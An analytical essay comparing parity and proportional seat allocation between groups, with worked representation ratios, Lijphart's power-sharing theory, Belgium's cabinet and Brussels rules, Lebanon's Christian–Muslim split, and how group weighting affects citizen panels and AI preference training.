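# Parity or proportional representation for groups in shared governance, from Belgium and Lebanon to AI panels

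## What do parity and proportional representation of groups mean?

Parity and proportional representation are two rules for dividing seats between groups that govern something together. Under parity, each recognised group gets the same number of seats, whatever its size. Under proportional representation, each group's share of the seats matches its share of the population. If two groups with 60 and 40 per cent of the population share ten seats, proportional representation gives them six and four, while parity gives them five each.

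The difference is only one seat, but if the body decides by simple majority, that seat lets the larger group win every vote on its own. Countries divided by language or religion, such as Belgium and Lebanon, have argued for generations over whether to use parity or proportional representation. The same choice has come up more recently as governments and companies convene panels of ordinary people to deliberate about AI, and as developers combine many people's judgements to settle how a model should behave. In both cases, somebody has to decide whether a large group should count for more than a small one.

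### The representation ratio

A group's representation ratio is its share of the seats divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means exact proportion, and a group with a ratio above 1 is overrepresented. In the ten-seat body, both groups have a ratio of 1 under proportional representation (0.6 ÷ 0.6 and 0.4 ÷ 0.4). Under parity, the larger group's ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83, and the smaller group's is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25. Each member of the smaller group then has 1.5 times as much representation as a member of the larger one.

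How drastic parity is depends on how unequal the groups are:

| Population shares | Rule | Seats | Ratio, larger group | Ratio, smaller group | Gap per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | Proportion | 6 / 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 / 40 | Parity | 5 / 5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 75 / 25 | Parity | 5 / 5 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 90 / 10 | Parity | 5 / 5 | 0.56 | 5 | 9 |

With two groups, the gap in representation per head under parity is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller. With *k* groups, a group whose population share is *p* has a ratio of representation to population of 1 ÷ (*k* × *p*), so parity favours every group of below-average size. Three groups of 50, 30 and 20 per cent have ratios of 0.67, 1.11 and 1.67.

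A smaller group can also be overrepresented without reaching parity. If the body had twenty seats and split them 11 to 9, the smaller group's ratio would be 1.125. Degressive proportionality makes this kind of compromise a general rule by giving larger groups more seats but fewer per head.

Most readers will know proportional representation as a way of running elections. *Patterns of Democracy* (Lijphart, 2012) describes its aim as turning votes into seats without over- or underrepresenting any party. The groups here are parties, and voters determine their sizes at each election. A proportional rule for language or religious groups needs some other count, usually a census, and a list of who belongs to each group.

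One body can also follow different rules for different sets of groups, so calling it proportional means little without saying which groups are meant. The Australian Senate has parity between states, because each state has the same number of senators despite very unequal populations, but voters elect those senators by a proportional method. In *The Westminster model and Westminster adapted*, Lijphart measured how far the parties' shares of seats differed from their shares of votes in twenty Senate elections, on an index where zero is a perfect match. The average was 4.15 per cent, well inside the range for countries with proportional elections. Australia's lower house, where seats follow population but the voting method favours large parties, scored 9.26.

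### Seats, decision rules and weights

Three choices are separate: who sits on a body, what number and kind of votes it needs in order to act (its decision rule), and how much each group's views weigh when somebody adds up opinions. Disputes about fairness between groups often treat these choices as one, and the ten-seat body shows why that is a mistake.

If all members of each group vote the same way (bloc voting), the larger group in the 6–4 split wins every vote under a simple majority. A double majority requires a majority inside each group, here four of the six and three of the four. The smaller group can then block any proposal, although its seats are still exactly proportionate. A 5–5 split under a simple majority has a similar effect, since neither bloc reaches six votes alone. It gives weaker protection, because one member who votes with the other bloc can break the tie, while a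 double majority needs the consent of three of the smaller group's four members.

In *Electoral Systems, Party Law and the Protection of Minorities*, a report for the Council of Europe, the Oxford political scientist David Hine (2009) wrote that a permanent minority may have representatives and still lack protection, and that proportional seats can leave it isolated and powerless if it is small or finds no allies. Holding a seat also doesn't guarantee equal voting power. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly may register as neither unionist nor nationalist, but Stojanović (2018) points out in *Political marginalization of "Others" in consociational regimes* that their votes then carry less power than their colleagues' votes on some key issues, because those decisions depend on support within the two named groups.

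Weights matter even where there are no seats. Suppose a survey of everyone in both groups finds that 70 per cent of the larger group and 25 per cent of the smaller group support a proposal. If each person counts once, support is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 25 = 52 per cent, and the proposal passes. If each group counts equally, the same responses average 47.5 per cent, and it fails. A group weight is the factor by which one multiplies a group's preferences. Weights of 0.83 for the larger group and 1.25 for the smaller make the two groups count equally, and these are the same figures as their representation ratios under parity.

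### Parity in the theory of power-sharing

Much of the theory about sharing government between groups comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who from the late 1960s tried to explain why some deeply divided countries were stable democracies. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, Lijphart (2002) acknowledges that the economist Arthur Lewis preceded him. Lewis argued in 1965 that the new states of West Africa needed broad coalitions, proportional elections and federal autonomy in place of British-style majority rule. He reasoned from what divided societies seemed to need, while Lijphart and others found similar institutions already operating in the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Austria and Lebanon.

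Lijphart's name for the pattern is consociational democracy. "Power-sharing" is the everyday term, and a looser one, which is why Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart, in *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, warn against treating the two as synonyms. The model has four elements, which Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, sets out from Lijphart's book *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977):

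- A joint executive, or grand coalition, in which the leaders of all significant groups take part in governing. It need not be a cabinet. The Dutch relied partly on councils such as their Social and Economic Council.
- Group autonomy, under which each group runs the affairs that concern it alone, such as its schools.
- Proportionality in sharing out public posts and money.
- A mutual veto, so that no important decision goes through against the declared opposition of one group.

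In 1977 Lijphart ranked the joint executive first and treated the other elements as supports for it. Stojanović notes that by 2004 Lijphart had ranked autonomy alongside the joint executive and left proportionality and the veto as secondary. Of the three choices above, the joint executive and proportionality mostly concern seats, and the veto is a decision rule.

In the 1977 book, Lijphart also wanted a more ambitious form of proportionality, in which each group influences decisions roughly in line with its numbers. He recognized that posts and budgets are easy to divide, but that a group with 40 per cent of the members cannot get 40 per cent of a yes-or-no decision. His remedy was to bargain over several issues at once, so that each group gives way on some and gets its way on others.

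He treats parity and the deliberate overrepresentation of small groups as two variations on proportionality, both of which depart further from majority rule than proportionality itself does. Parity is the fullest form of overrepresentation, in which the smaller group's share equals the largest group's. He recommends these variations above all for a society of two groups of unequal size, because proportional representation there gives the majority group a majority of the seats, as in the 6–4 body. With three groups of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, every group needs a partner to win a vote, so the case for parity is much weaker.

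The recommendation fits Lijphart's wider view of when power-sharing works. In the 2002 article, he names the absence of a majority group as one of the two most important favourable conditions, along with rough economic equality between groups. Wolff and Cordell, in *Power sharing*, also list groups of about equal size among his conditions. Parity creates that balance within the body when the population lacks it. Lijphart cites Northern Ireland as a warning about majority control. A cohesive majority controlled the government there and kept the peace for four decades, until violence broke out in the late 1960s. The case is evidence about the danger of permanent majority control, but it does not show whether equal seats would have prevented the violence or whether a veto would have worked as well.

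Parity also requires naming the groups in advance, which proportional representation can do without. Belgium's constitution names Dutch and French speakers, who each supply half of the ministers, and Lebanon's divides the 128 seats of parliament evenly between Christians and Muslims, as Bogaards describes in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*. Lijphart came to prefer systems in which groups define themselves by forming parties and winning votes. According to Stojanović, he counted seven advantages of such systems and one real drawback, that they leave no way to overrepresent a minority. Some scholars are looking for a remedy. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation*, for instance, considers electoral rules, such as a cap on seats, that would favour small groups without listing them beforehand.

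Centripetalists, a rival school that follows the political scientist Donald Horowitz, would rather reward politicians for winning votes across group lines than guarantee seats to each group. In their view, 5–5 and 6–4 splits share a fault because both build on the division between the groups. But in practice, Bogaards finds, many present-day power-sharing systems contain both kinds of rules.

### Panels chosen by lot

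Lijphart wrote about leaders of parties or communities. The members of a deliberative panel, by contrast, are usually ordinary people who learn about a question from experts and advocates, discuss it over several days, and make recommendations. A well-known example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 citizen members discussed abortion before the 2018 referendum. Organisers often choose members by lot. They send invitations to thousands of random addresses, ask the volunteers for details such as age, sex and region, and then draw the panel at random from those volunteers.

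A lottery produces proportion only on average. In a random draw of ten people from the 60/40 population, the chance of getting exactly six and four is about 25 per cent, and roughly one draw in twenty leaves the smaller group with a single member or none. In a panel of a hundred, the smaller group would usually hold between 30 and 50 seats, which is still a wide range. People who accept the invitation also differ from those who ignore it. Organisers therefore set quotas, meaning a lower and an upper limit on how many members may come from a named group, and draw at random within them. For a hundred seats, the same lottery could keep the panel close to proportion with limits of 38 and 42 for the smaller group, or impose parity with limits of 50 and 50.

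People chosen this way have no party to instruct them, so bloc voting is less certain than in a parliament. A panel's recommendations are binding only if an authority has agreed to adopt them.

### How people's preferences reach an AI model

After training a language model on a vast amount of text, a developer has to shape how it answers. One method is preference learning, in which people see two answers to the same request and say which is better. The developer then fits a formula that gives higher scores to the answers people tend to choose. In the most common version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Further training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Suppose that everyone in the 60 per cent group prefers A and everyone in the 40 per cent group prefers B. If each judgement counts once, the best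 fit puts A ahead by the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, about 0.41, and training favours A for all users, including those who preferred B. If the two groups have equal weight, the lead is zero. In a second method, the developer writes a document of principles, sometimes called a constitution, and trains or instructs the model to follow it, often with another model judging the answers against the text. Some developers have asked members of the public to help write these principles. What the document contains then depends partly on how the seats are divided and what the decision rule is, if a panel drafts it, or on how the groups are weighted, if the developer pools survey answers instead.

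## How does Belgium combine language parity with proportional seats?

Belgium divides its federal ministers equally between Dutch and French speakers but allocates seats in the lower house of parliament by population. Dutch speakers make up roughly 60 per cent of the country and French speakers roughly 40 per cent, so parity in the federal cabinet favours French speakers. In Brussels, most residents use French, and the rules favour the Dutch-speaking minority. These shares are estimates, because the Belgian census does not record language.

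### Equal numbers of ministers

Article 99 of the Belgian constitution limits the Council of Ministers, the federal cabinet, to fifteen members. It requires equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking members, "with the possible exception of the prime minister" (English text from Constitute Project, *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*).

Parliament wrote language parity in the cabinet into the constitution in 1970 as part of a bargain. Dutch speakers could outvote French speakers on any ordinary law, and many wanted control over their own cultural affairs. French speakers feared becoming a permanent minority. Dutch-speaking politicians accepted parity in the cabinet and new blocking powers for French speakers in parliament. In return, French-speaking politicians accepted cultural autonomy for the language communities and equal numbers in the executive of the Brussels conurbation, where Dutch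 speakers were outnumbered.

Article 99 reserves no post for the German-speaking community, which the constitution also recognises. Its parity rule also excludes secretaries of state, who are ministers' deputies and belong to the government but not to the cabinet. A government can therefore have more members from one language group even when its cabinet complies with the constitution.

Bart De Wever's cabinet, which took office on 3 February 2025, had the full fifteen members and no secretaries of state. Besides De Wever, a Dutch speaker, *Who's in Belgium's new Federal Government?* (The Brussels Times, 2025) lists seven ministers from Dutch-language parties and seven from French-language parties. The Dutch-language group has three ministers from De Wever's N-VA (Flemish nationalists), two from Vooruit (socialists) and two from CD&V (Christian Democrats). The French-language group has four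 from MR (liberals) and three from Les Engagés (centrists). The article's text gives only six Dutch-speaking ministers, which is a mistake, because it also gives seven French-speaking ministers and a total of fourteen.

Fourteen posts divided 60 to 40 would give Dutch speakers 8.4 and French speakers 5.6, or eight and six after rounding. Parity therefore moved one post from Dutch speakers to French speakers, and the representation ratios were 0.83 and 1.25. With the prime minister included, Dutch speakers held eight of fifteen posts where proportion would have given them nine, and the ratios were 0.89 and 1.17. The Belgian cabinet by convention decides by consensus, so the extra Dutch-speaking member matters less than in a body that votes by simple majority.

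That government was still in office on 3 December 2026, though it was in danger of falling. De Wever submitted his resignation on 2 November after budget talks failed (ABC News, *Belgian PM quits after budget talks fail*, 2026), and King Philippe had refused it by 6 November (Bonse, *Regierungskrise in Belgien*, 2026). By the end of November, Vooruit was the only coalition party still opposing an agreement (The Brussels Times, *Vooruit or back to the start*, 2026). It wanted higher taxes on millionaires and smaller cuts to the indexation of wages and pensions. De Wever then told parliament that he would call a final round of talks, and warned that the government could fall if the parties had no budget by 1 January (Business AM, *De Wever annonce un conclave budgétaire, mais Vooruit refuse de négocier*, 2026).

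Of the four parties on the other side of the dispute, two are Dutch-speaking and two are French-speaking. The dispute is about taxes and spending, and having equal numbers of ministers from each language group does little to resolve it.

### Seats by population in the Chamber

The lower house, the Chamber of Representatives, has 150 members. Article 63 of the constitution allocates these seats to electoral districts by population. Dividing the country's population by 150 gives the number of inhabitants per seat, and each district gets one seat for each time it reaches that number. In a country of 12 million people, the number would be 80,000, so a district with a million inhabitants would get twelve seats and have 40,000 inhabitants left over. Any unassigned seats go to the districts with the largest remainders. Voters in each district then elect its members by a proportional method.

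The formula is based on the number of inhabitants, not their language. But Belgian parties mostly compete in one language, with Dutch-language parties in Flanders and French-language parties in Wallonia, so each language group still gets a roughly proportional share of seats. If the population of Flanders grows faster than that of Wallonia, seats shift from Wallonia to Flanders after the next ten-yearly count, but the split in the cabinet does not depend on population.

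Of the sixty senators in the upper house, 35 belong to the Dutch-speaking side, 24 to the French-speaking side and one to the German-speaking community. These shares, about 58, 40 and 2 per cent, are also close to the population shares, but they would stay the same if the population changed.

The Chamber protects French speakers through its voting rules. Its members form a Dutch and a French language group, and certain laws need a special majority. Suppose that the Dutch group has 90 members, the French group has 60, and everyone votes. An ordinary law needs 76 votes, so Dutch-speaking members could pass it alone. A special law, such as one that redraws the language boundary, needs two thirds of all votes (100) and a majority within each group (46 and 31). Thirty French-speaking members, a fifth of the Chamber, could therefore defeat it.

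Ordinary bills are subject to a weaker device, often called the alarm bell. If three quarters of a language group (45 of the 60) sign a motion that a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities, the Chamber must suspend work on the bill. The cabinet then has thirty days to give a reasoned opinion, after which the Chamber votes. Each group can do this only once per bill, and not at all for budgets. The alarm bell can therefore delay a bill but not veto it, though it also moves the dispute from a chamber where French speakers are outnumbered to a cabinet where they have half of the ministers, not counting the prime minister.

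The support of any 76 members is enough to form a federal government, even without a majority in each language group. De Smet (2025), in *Proposition de loi spéciale modifiant la loi spéciale du 12 janvier 1989*, points out that in recent decades federal governments have often lacked a majority in one of the two groups.

### The opposite minority in Brussels

The parliament of the Brussels-Capital Region has 89 seats. French-language lists share 72 of them and Dutch-language lists share 17, however many votes each side receives. Nassaux (2026) explains in *Un gouvernement bruxellois après 613 jours ?* that no list may be bilingual. Each candidate belongs to one language group, determined by the language of their identity card, and cannot change groups at a later election. Voters are not assigned to a group and may choose a list from either side.

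The fixed split dates from a political agreement of 2001. To estimate how far it departs from proportion, De Smet uses the language of residents' income tax returns, 91.67 per cent of which are in French and 8.33 per cent in Dutch. On this measure, Dutch speakers have a representation ratio of 2.3 in the parliament (19.1 ÷ 8.33), and French speakers one of 0.88. Tax returns are only a rough guide, because many people in Brussels speak neither language at home but must still file in one of them, and residents who file no return are not counted.

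The regional government has five members: a minister-president and two ministers from each language group. As in Article 99, parity excludes the head of government, but here the minority is far smaller. With two of the five posts, Dutch speakers have a ratio of 4.8 on the tax figures. There are also three secretaries of state, at least one of whom must come from the Dutch-language group.

Brussels is unusual in requiring a double majority. The five candidates need the signatures of at least 45 of the 89 members, including at least 37 of the 72 in the French-language group and nine of the 17 in the Dutch-language group. If the groups cannot agree on a joint list, a majority of each group must sign for its own candidates. Some legislation, such as that on local authorities, also needs a majority in both groups.

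| | Federal level | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | French speakers, about 40% | Dutch speakers, about 8% by tax returns |
| Seats in the elected chamber | Follow population | Fixed at 72 and 17 |
| Ministers | Equal numbers, prime minister possibly excepted | Two and two, minister-president excepted |
| Support needed to form a government | 76 of 150 | 45 of 89, with a majority in each group |

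### How much of the 613-day delay was due to the double majority?

After the regional election of 9 June 2024, Brussels went 613 days without an agreement on a new government. The old one stayed on as a caretaker and could spend each month only a twelfth of the 2024 budget. De Smet, who blames the double majority, wants to abolish it. The case for blaming it is easy to see from the results on the Dutch-language side, where eight parties shared 17 seats:

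- Groen (greens): 4
- Team Fouad Ahidar (a new list): 3
- N-VA, Open VLD (liberals), Vooruit and Vlaams Belang (far right): 2 each
- CD&V and PVDA (far left): 1 each

A majority needed nine seats. The negotiators tried no combination that included Vlaams Belang or PVDA, which left 14 seats. MR had serious objections to governing with Team Fouad Ahidar, and without that party there were 11. PS, the French-speaking socialists, refused to govern with N-VA, which left nine. So if both objections held, any one of the remaining parties (Groen, Open VLD, Vooruit and CD&V) could prevent a government, even though CD&V had only one of the parliament's 89 seats.

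Four Dutch-language parties also had only three posts to share, two ministers and one secretary of state, so one of them would get nothing.

The French-language side had a majority early. MR, PS and Les Engagés began negotiating by August 2024 with 44 of the 72 seats. Nassaux's chronology of what followed shows five attempts that failed before the one that succeeded:

| When | French-language parties | Dutch-language parties | What happened |
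|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | MR, PS, Les Engagés | Groen, Open VLD, Vooruit (8 of 17) | CD&V would not supply the ninth seat without a post |
| December 2024 | The same three | Groen, Open VLD, Vooruit, N-VA (10 of 17) | PS refused N-VA |
| Early 2025 | The same three | Groen, Open VLD, Vooruit, CD&V (9 of 17) | Open VLD refused to join without N-VA |
| May–June 2025 | PS, Écolo (greens), PTB (far left) | Groen, Team Fouad Ahidar, Vooruit (9 of 17) | Vooruit refused |
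| December 2025–January 2026 | PS, Les Engagés, Écolo, DéFI | No majority | Open VLD refused to negotiate |
| February 2026 | MR, PS, Les Engagés | Groen, Anders (formerly Open VLD), Vooruit, CD&V (9 of 17) | Agreement |

If a government had needed only a simple majority of the whole parliament, the first attempt would have had 52 seats, seven more than required. The three French-language parties could have governed with any one Dutch-language party, and CD&V's refusal would not have mattered. The December 2024 clash would also have been less serious. Belga News Agency's *Brussels coalition talks resume as seven parties seek breakthrough* describes a deadlock between a Flemish liberal party that would not negotiate without N-VA and a socialist party that would not govern with it. The two refusals caused a deadlock only because the Dutch-language side could not reach nine seats without one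 of the two parties.

But the double majority had been in place since 1989, and by De Smet's own account the parties formed every Brussels government up to 2019 within two months of the election. The rule alone cannot explain a delay ten times as long. The number of parties, however, had changed. De Ruiter notes in *Brussels government reaches coalition agreement after 600-day deadlock* that Belgium also went 541 days without a federal government in 2010 and 2011. Forming a federal government does not require a double majority. The comparison is imperfect, since the federal parties were also negotiating a state reform that needed a special majority.

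Several of the quarrels had little to do with language. MR and PS, the two largest parties on the French-language side, each tried to build a majority without the other. MR failed because Écolo would not join. PS and Les Engagés were one seat short of a majority on the French-language side in December 2025, until a member elected for PTB joined the PS group. The parties also disagreed about how fast to cut the deficit.

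The final coalition is the best evidence that party choices account for much of the delay. According to The Brussels Times' *White smoke* (2026), the parties had tried to form the same seven-party coalition three times before. There had been no election since, and the double majority still applied. This time, Anders dropped its demand to include N-VA, CD&V agreed to support a government in which it had no minister, and a lower estimate of the deficit (€1 billion instead of €1.3 billion) made it easier for liberals and socialists to agree on savings. The region was also running out of money.

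The double majority gave very small parties the power to block a government, and the parties chose to use it. It isn't possible to say how many of the 613 days each cause added. If either the rule or the refusals had been relaxed early on, a government would probably have formed much sooner, although under a simple majority MR and PS would still have had to settle their differences or find other partners.

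When the coalition reached agreement on 12 February 2026, it held nine of the 17 Dutch-language seats and, after some members had changed parties, 46 of the 72 French-language seats. *Brussels ministers elected by new Parliament* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that 41 French-speaking and nine Dutch-speaking members signed the list of ministers two days later. The coalition therefore has nine more French-language seats than it needs for a majority, but no Dutch-language seats to spare. Nassaux describes how it could lose its Dutch-language majority without an election. A substitute on the Groen list has since joined Team Fouad Ahidar, and if she replaced a Groen member, the coalition would drop to eight Dutch-language seats.

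The double majority did not give the Dutch-language side a free choice of partners either. In December 2024 its parties had assembled a coalition with ten of the 17 seats, but a French-language party rejected it. According to Brussels Signal's *Brussels agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock*, Mathias Vanden Borre, who represents N-VA in Brussels, complained that PS had sidelined the Flemish community. His party lost out, and the four Dutch-language parties in the government obviously disagree. But he is right that a rule requiring consent from both groups lets each reject the other's preferred partners.

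### The proposal for proportional seats

De Smet put his bill before the Chamber on 27 October 2025, during the deadlock. He argues for one side, as a member of DéFI, a party that defends French speakers in Brussels. The bill would abolish the 72–17 split and let Brussels residents vote in a single contest, in which parties could run bilingual lists. It would also cut the parliament from 89 members to 60 and remove the double majority.

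He argues mainly that votes should count equally. In 2014, 409,048 people voted for French-language lists and 53,379 for Dutch-language ones. Each French-language seat took 5,681 votes and each Dutch-language seat 3,140, so a Dutch-language vote carried about 1.8 times as much weight. Dutch-language lists would have had about ten of the 89 seats if seats were strictly proportional to those votes, and seven if they were proportional to the tax returns in each language.

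De Smet also argues the guarantee encourages parties and voters to cross between language groups. A list needs 5 per cent of the votes on its own side to qualify for seats. In 2014 that meant about 2,700 votes on the Dutch-language side and 20,500 on the French-language side, so a new party could enter parliament far more easily by presenting itself as Dutch-language. He says some French-speaking voters also chose Dutch-language lists because a few dozen votes could decide a seat there. The vote for those lists rose from 53,379 in 2014 to 69,996 in 2019 and 80,739 in 2024, although he says the Dutch-speaking share of the population hardly changed.

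The incentive to cross is real, and an increase of 51 per cent in ten years is consistent with crossing, but it does not show how many voters crossed or why. De Smet attributes the observation to political analysts and does not give a survey of voters. New lists may have attracted people who liked the candidates or who would not otherwise have voted.

If De Smet is right about crossing, his other argument, that French-language votes weigh less, is weaker. The number of Dutch-language seats is fixed, so every extra vote on that side lowers the weight of all of them. By 2024 there were 4,749 votes for each Dutch-language seat. Had the French-language vote stayed at its 2014 level, the gap would have fallen from 1.8 to 1.2. He maintains that French-language votes still weigh less. But a gap narrowed this way would not reassure Dutch speakers, because other people would be helping to choose the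 17 members meant to represent them. Under the double majority rule, nine of those members can block a government. The law controls which group a candidate belongs to, but it guarantees seats to lists, and anyone can vote for a list.

The usual reply to De Smet, which he himself reports as the general view, is that the Brussels guarantee mirrors the one protecting French speakers at federal level. This is a serious objection to treating Brussels in isolation, because the bargain of 1970 linked the two guarantees from the start. Anyone who thinks that seats in Brussels must follow numbers would have to explain why French speakers, with about 40 per cent of Belgium's population, should keep half of the federal ministers.

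De Smet answers that the Brussels and federal rules don't mirror each other exactly, because only Brussels requires a double majority to form a government. He is right, and French speakers have no extra seats in the Chamber either. But a group with 40 per cent of the seats is hard to leave out of a federal coalition altogether, unlike one with 8 per cent, which is easy to exclude. After the changes of party, MR, PS and Les Engagés together had 46 seats, enough to govern Brussels alone under a simple majority. Under De Smet's bill, Dutch speakers would keep their ministerial posts, but French-language parties could supply most or all of the votes that fill them.

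This seems to me a better argument for keeping some kind of consent rule than for keeping exactly 17 seats.

On 5 November 2025, De Smet introduced a narrower bill, his second *Proposition de loi spéciale modifiant la loi spéciale du 12 janvier 1989* (2025), which would end the double majority but keep the 72–17 split.

Both bills also refer to a judgment of 25 March 2003 by what is now the Constitutional Court. The 2001 agreement had included a safeguard in case a party hostile to basic freedoms won half or more of the Dutch-language seats and used them to paralyse the region. In that case, the assembly of the Flemish Community Commission, which handles Dutch-language community affairs in Brussels, would gain five members and could take part in electing the regional government. The five would be unelected candidates from the Brussels lists, but they would be divided between parties according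 to the results of the Flemish parliament election.

The Court annulled the provision for the five members. According to De Smet, it held that the enlarged assembly did not reflect the will of Brussels voters, and that treating those voters differently without an admissible justification breached the constitution's guarantees of equality. He does not cite the judgment as a ruling against the 72–17 split, which remained in force for the 2024 election. The reasoning he quotes allows unequal treatment that has an admissible justification, so it does not establish that seats must be proportional.

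Changing either the split or the double majority would require a special law. De Smet would therefore need two thirds of the votes in both federal houses and a majority in each language group. That includes a majority of the Dutch-speaking members, whose counterparts in Brussels benefit from the present rules.

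## What has Lebanon's fixed Christian–Muslim split done as the population changed?

Lebanon has changed the division of parliamentary seats between Christians and Muslims only once since independence. Christians had six seats for every five Muslim ones until the Taif Agreement of 1989, which gave each side half. Christians have meanwhile fallen from about half of the population to about a third. They are therefore more overrepresented today than under the older rule, even though the agreement reduced their share of parliament. The population figures are rough, because Lebanon last held a census in 1932.

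### From six-to-five to equal halves

The 1932 census counted 785,543 people, of whom 50.0 per cent were Christian, 42.0 per cent Muslim and 6.8 per cent Druze. The Druze are a separate religious community that grew out of Shia Islam, and Lebanon counts their seats in the Muslim half. On that basis the two sides were almost equal in number, with 392,544 Christians and 383,180 Muslims and Druze.

At independence in 1943, Christian and Muslim leaders agreed to share power in the unwritten National Pact. By convention, the president is a Maronite (a member of Lebanon's largest Christian church), the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Parliament had six Christian seats for every five Muslim seats. In the chamber elected in 1972, the last before the civil war of 1975 to 1990, Christians had 54 seats and Muslims 45.

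Measured against the census, this ratio slightly favoured Christians, whose share of seats was 1.09 times their share of the population, compared with 0.93 times for Muslims and Druze. Later official estimates came closer to the Christian share of seats, putting Christians at 52.1 per cent of the population in 1943 and 54.7 per cent in 1956, the latter almost exactly six elevenths. But no census tested these estimates, and nobody can say exactly when Muslims became the majority.

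A ratio like six to five is hard to defend except as a reflection of the population, so it loses its justification when the population changes. An equal split can be justified by the idea that the two communities are partners whatever their numbers. A new count wouldn't disprove that idea, though it could show how underrepresented the larger community is.

Members of the 1972 parliament negotiated the new split in the Saudi city of Taif. Their agreement (Peace Accords Matrix, *Taif Accord*) raised the number of seats from 99 to 108 and divided them equally between Christians and Muslims. All nine new seats went to Muslims, so Christians lost none. A 1992 law raised the total to 128, with 64 on each side. Its stated purpose was to adjust the shares of the Druze and of Greek Catholics, a smaller Christian church. Both times, Lebanon changed the balance by adding seats, which is easier than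 removing them.

Parity usually moves seats from the larger group to the smaller one, as it does in Belgium's cabinet. At Taif it moved seats from Christians, the smaller group, to Muslims, the larger one, because Christians already had more than half. With today's population, the old six-to-five ratio would give a Christian about 2.7 times as much representation as a Muslim. Equal halves give a Christian about 2.3 times as much.

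### Eleven kinds of seat

*Lebanon*, a chapter on voter registration by the National Democratic Institute, summarises two further constitutional rules. The seats in each half must be divided in proportion between its religious communities, and seats must also be proportional between regions. So the system has parity between the halves and, in principle, proportional representation inside them.

The table compares the seats with estimates by Statistics Lebanon, a Beirut research firm, which the US State Department cited in 2023.

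| Community | Seats | Share of population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 34 | 16.0% | 1.66 |
| Greek Orthodox | 14 | 7.6% | 1.44 |
| Other Christian | 16 | 6.9% | 1.82 |
| Sunni | 27 | 31.2% | 0.68 |
| Shia | 27 | 32.2% | 0.66 |
| Druze | 8 | 5.5% | 1.14 |
| Alawite | 2 | 0.6% (with Ismailis) | 2.60 |

If these estimates are roughly right, the seats inside the Muslim half are not proportional either. Druze hold an eighth of those seats but make up about a twelfth of the Muslim half's population. Parity leaves only Sunnis and Shias underrepresented, while the two smaller communities in their half are overrepresented. Each community's number of seats has not changed since 1992, so the division of seats among communities has become fixed too.

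Voters of any religion can vote for any list in their district and then mark a preferred candidate on it. Lists win seats according to their votes. Those seats then go to candidates, but only while a seat for the candidate's own community is still free. A candidate can therefore lose while another wins with far fewer preferential votes, as the UN Development Programme's *Parliamentary Elections Key Results 2022* (2022) shows for the Beirut 1 district. Ziad Abi Chaker, a Maronite, received 3,142 preferential votes and lost because another list's candidate took the district's only Maronite seat. Cynthia Zarazir, on Abi Chaker's list, won the seat for small Christian churches with 486.

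### A temporary rule with no end date

The drafters at Taif presented equal halves as temporary. The accord's seat rules apply "until the Chamber of Deputies passes an election law free of sectarian restriction". Article 24 of the constitution adopted the same condition in 1990. Article 95 requires the parliament elected in equal halves to work towards "the abolition of political confessionalism", meaning the division of public office by religious community. It calls for a transitional plan and a national committee, headed by the president, to propose the steps.

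The accord also provided for a senate representing every religious community, with powers limited to crucial issues. It was to be created with the first parliament elected without sectarian seats. This was a sensible trade in principle, since the communities would keep a say over the questions that worried them most while a parliament elected without regard to religion handled ordinary laws. Lebanon has never elected such a parliament, so it has no senate.

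Neither article sets a deadline, and the arrangement helped to elect the members who must end it. The accord also treats an election law as a major issue, which needs the approval of two thirds of the cabinet if ministers can't reach consensus. A minority can therefore keep the temporary rule in place by refusing to replace it. A fixed date, or a default rule that took effect if parliament failed to act, would have put more pressure on those who benefit from delay.

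### How many voters are there per seat?

Without a census, the voter rolls are the closest thing to an official count. L'Orient Today's *Mapping Lebanon I* describes their limits. The interior ministry automatically registers almost every citizen over 21 in the district where their father was registered or, for married women, where their husband was. Emigrants stay on the rolls. Dead people whose families have not reported the death also stay on until they would have turned 100. Some citizens are missing because their parents never registered their birth.

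The rolls for the 2022 election contained 3,967,507 people, or about 31,000 per seat. The interior ministry opened newer preliminary rolls for checking in February 2026, but the 2022 rolls are the last ones used in a parliamentary election. UNDP gives the totals by district, and sorting the fifteen districts by the religion of their seats shows a clear pattern:

| Districts | Seats | Registered voters | Voters per seat |
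|---|---|---|---|
| All seats Christian (three districts) | 26 | 576,230 | 22,200 |
| Most seats Christian (four) | 33 | 841,208 | 25,500 |
| Equal numbers (one) | 6 | 171,746 | 28,600 |
| Most seats Muslim (seven) | 63 | 2,378,323 | 37,800 |

The gap is widest between the three all-Christian districts and South 2 and South 3, where 16 of the 18 seats are reserved for Muslims. South 2 and South 3 have 45,900 voters per seat. If seats followed the number of voters, these two districts would have about 27 seats instead of 18, and the three Christian districts about 19 instead of 26.

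So the constitution's requirements conflict. Parliament could give the south its proportional share of seats only by adding Muslim seats, which would upset the equal halves, or by creating Christian seats in places with few Christian voters. A Christian's vote in the south also carries less weight than a Muslim's vote in Beirut 1, because everyone in a district chooses from the same lists.

If the figure for the all-Christian districts, 22,200 voters per seat, held for all 64 Christian seats, Christians would make up about 1.42 million voters, or 36 per cent of the rolls. That would leave 2.55 million voters for the other 64 seats, or 39,800 per seat. On this estimate, a Christian's vote has 1.8 times the weight of a Muslim's. The true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower, since some Muslims vote in the all-Christian districts and the number of Christians per seat may differ elsewhere.

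| Population figure | Christian share | Seats | Ratio, Christians | Ratio, Muslims and Druze | Gap per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 census | 50.0% | Six to five | 1.09 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 1956 official estimate | 54.7% | Six to five | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
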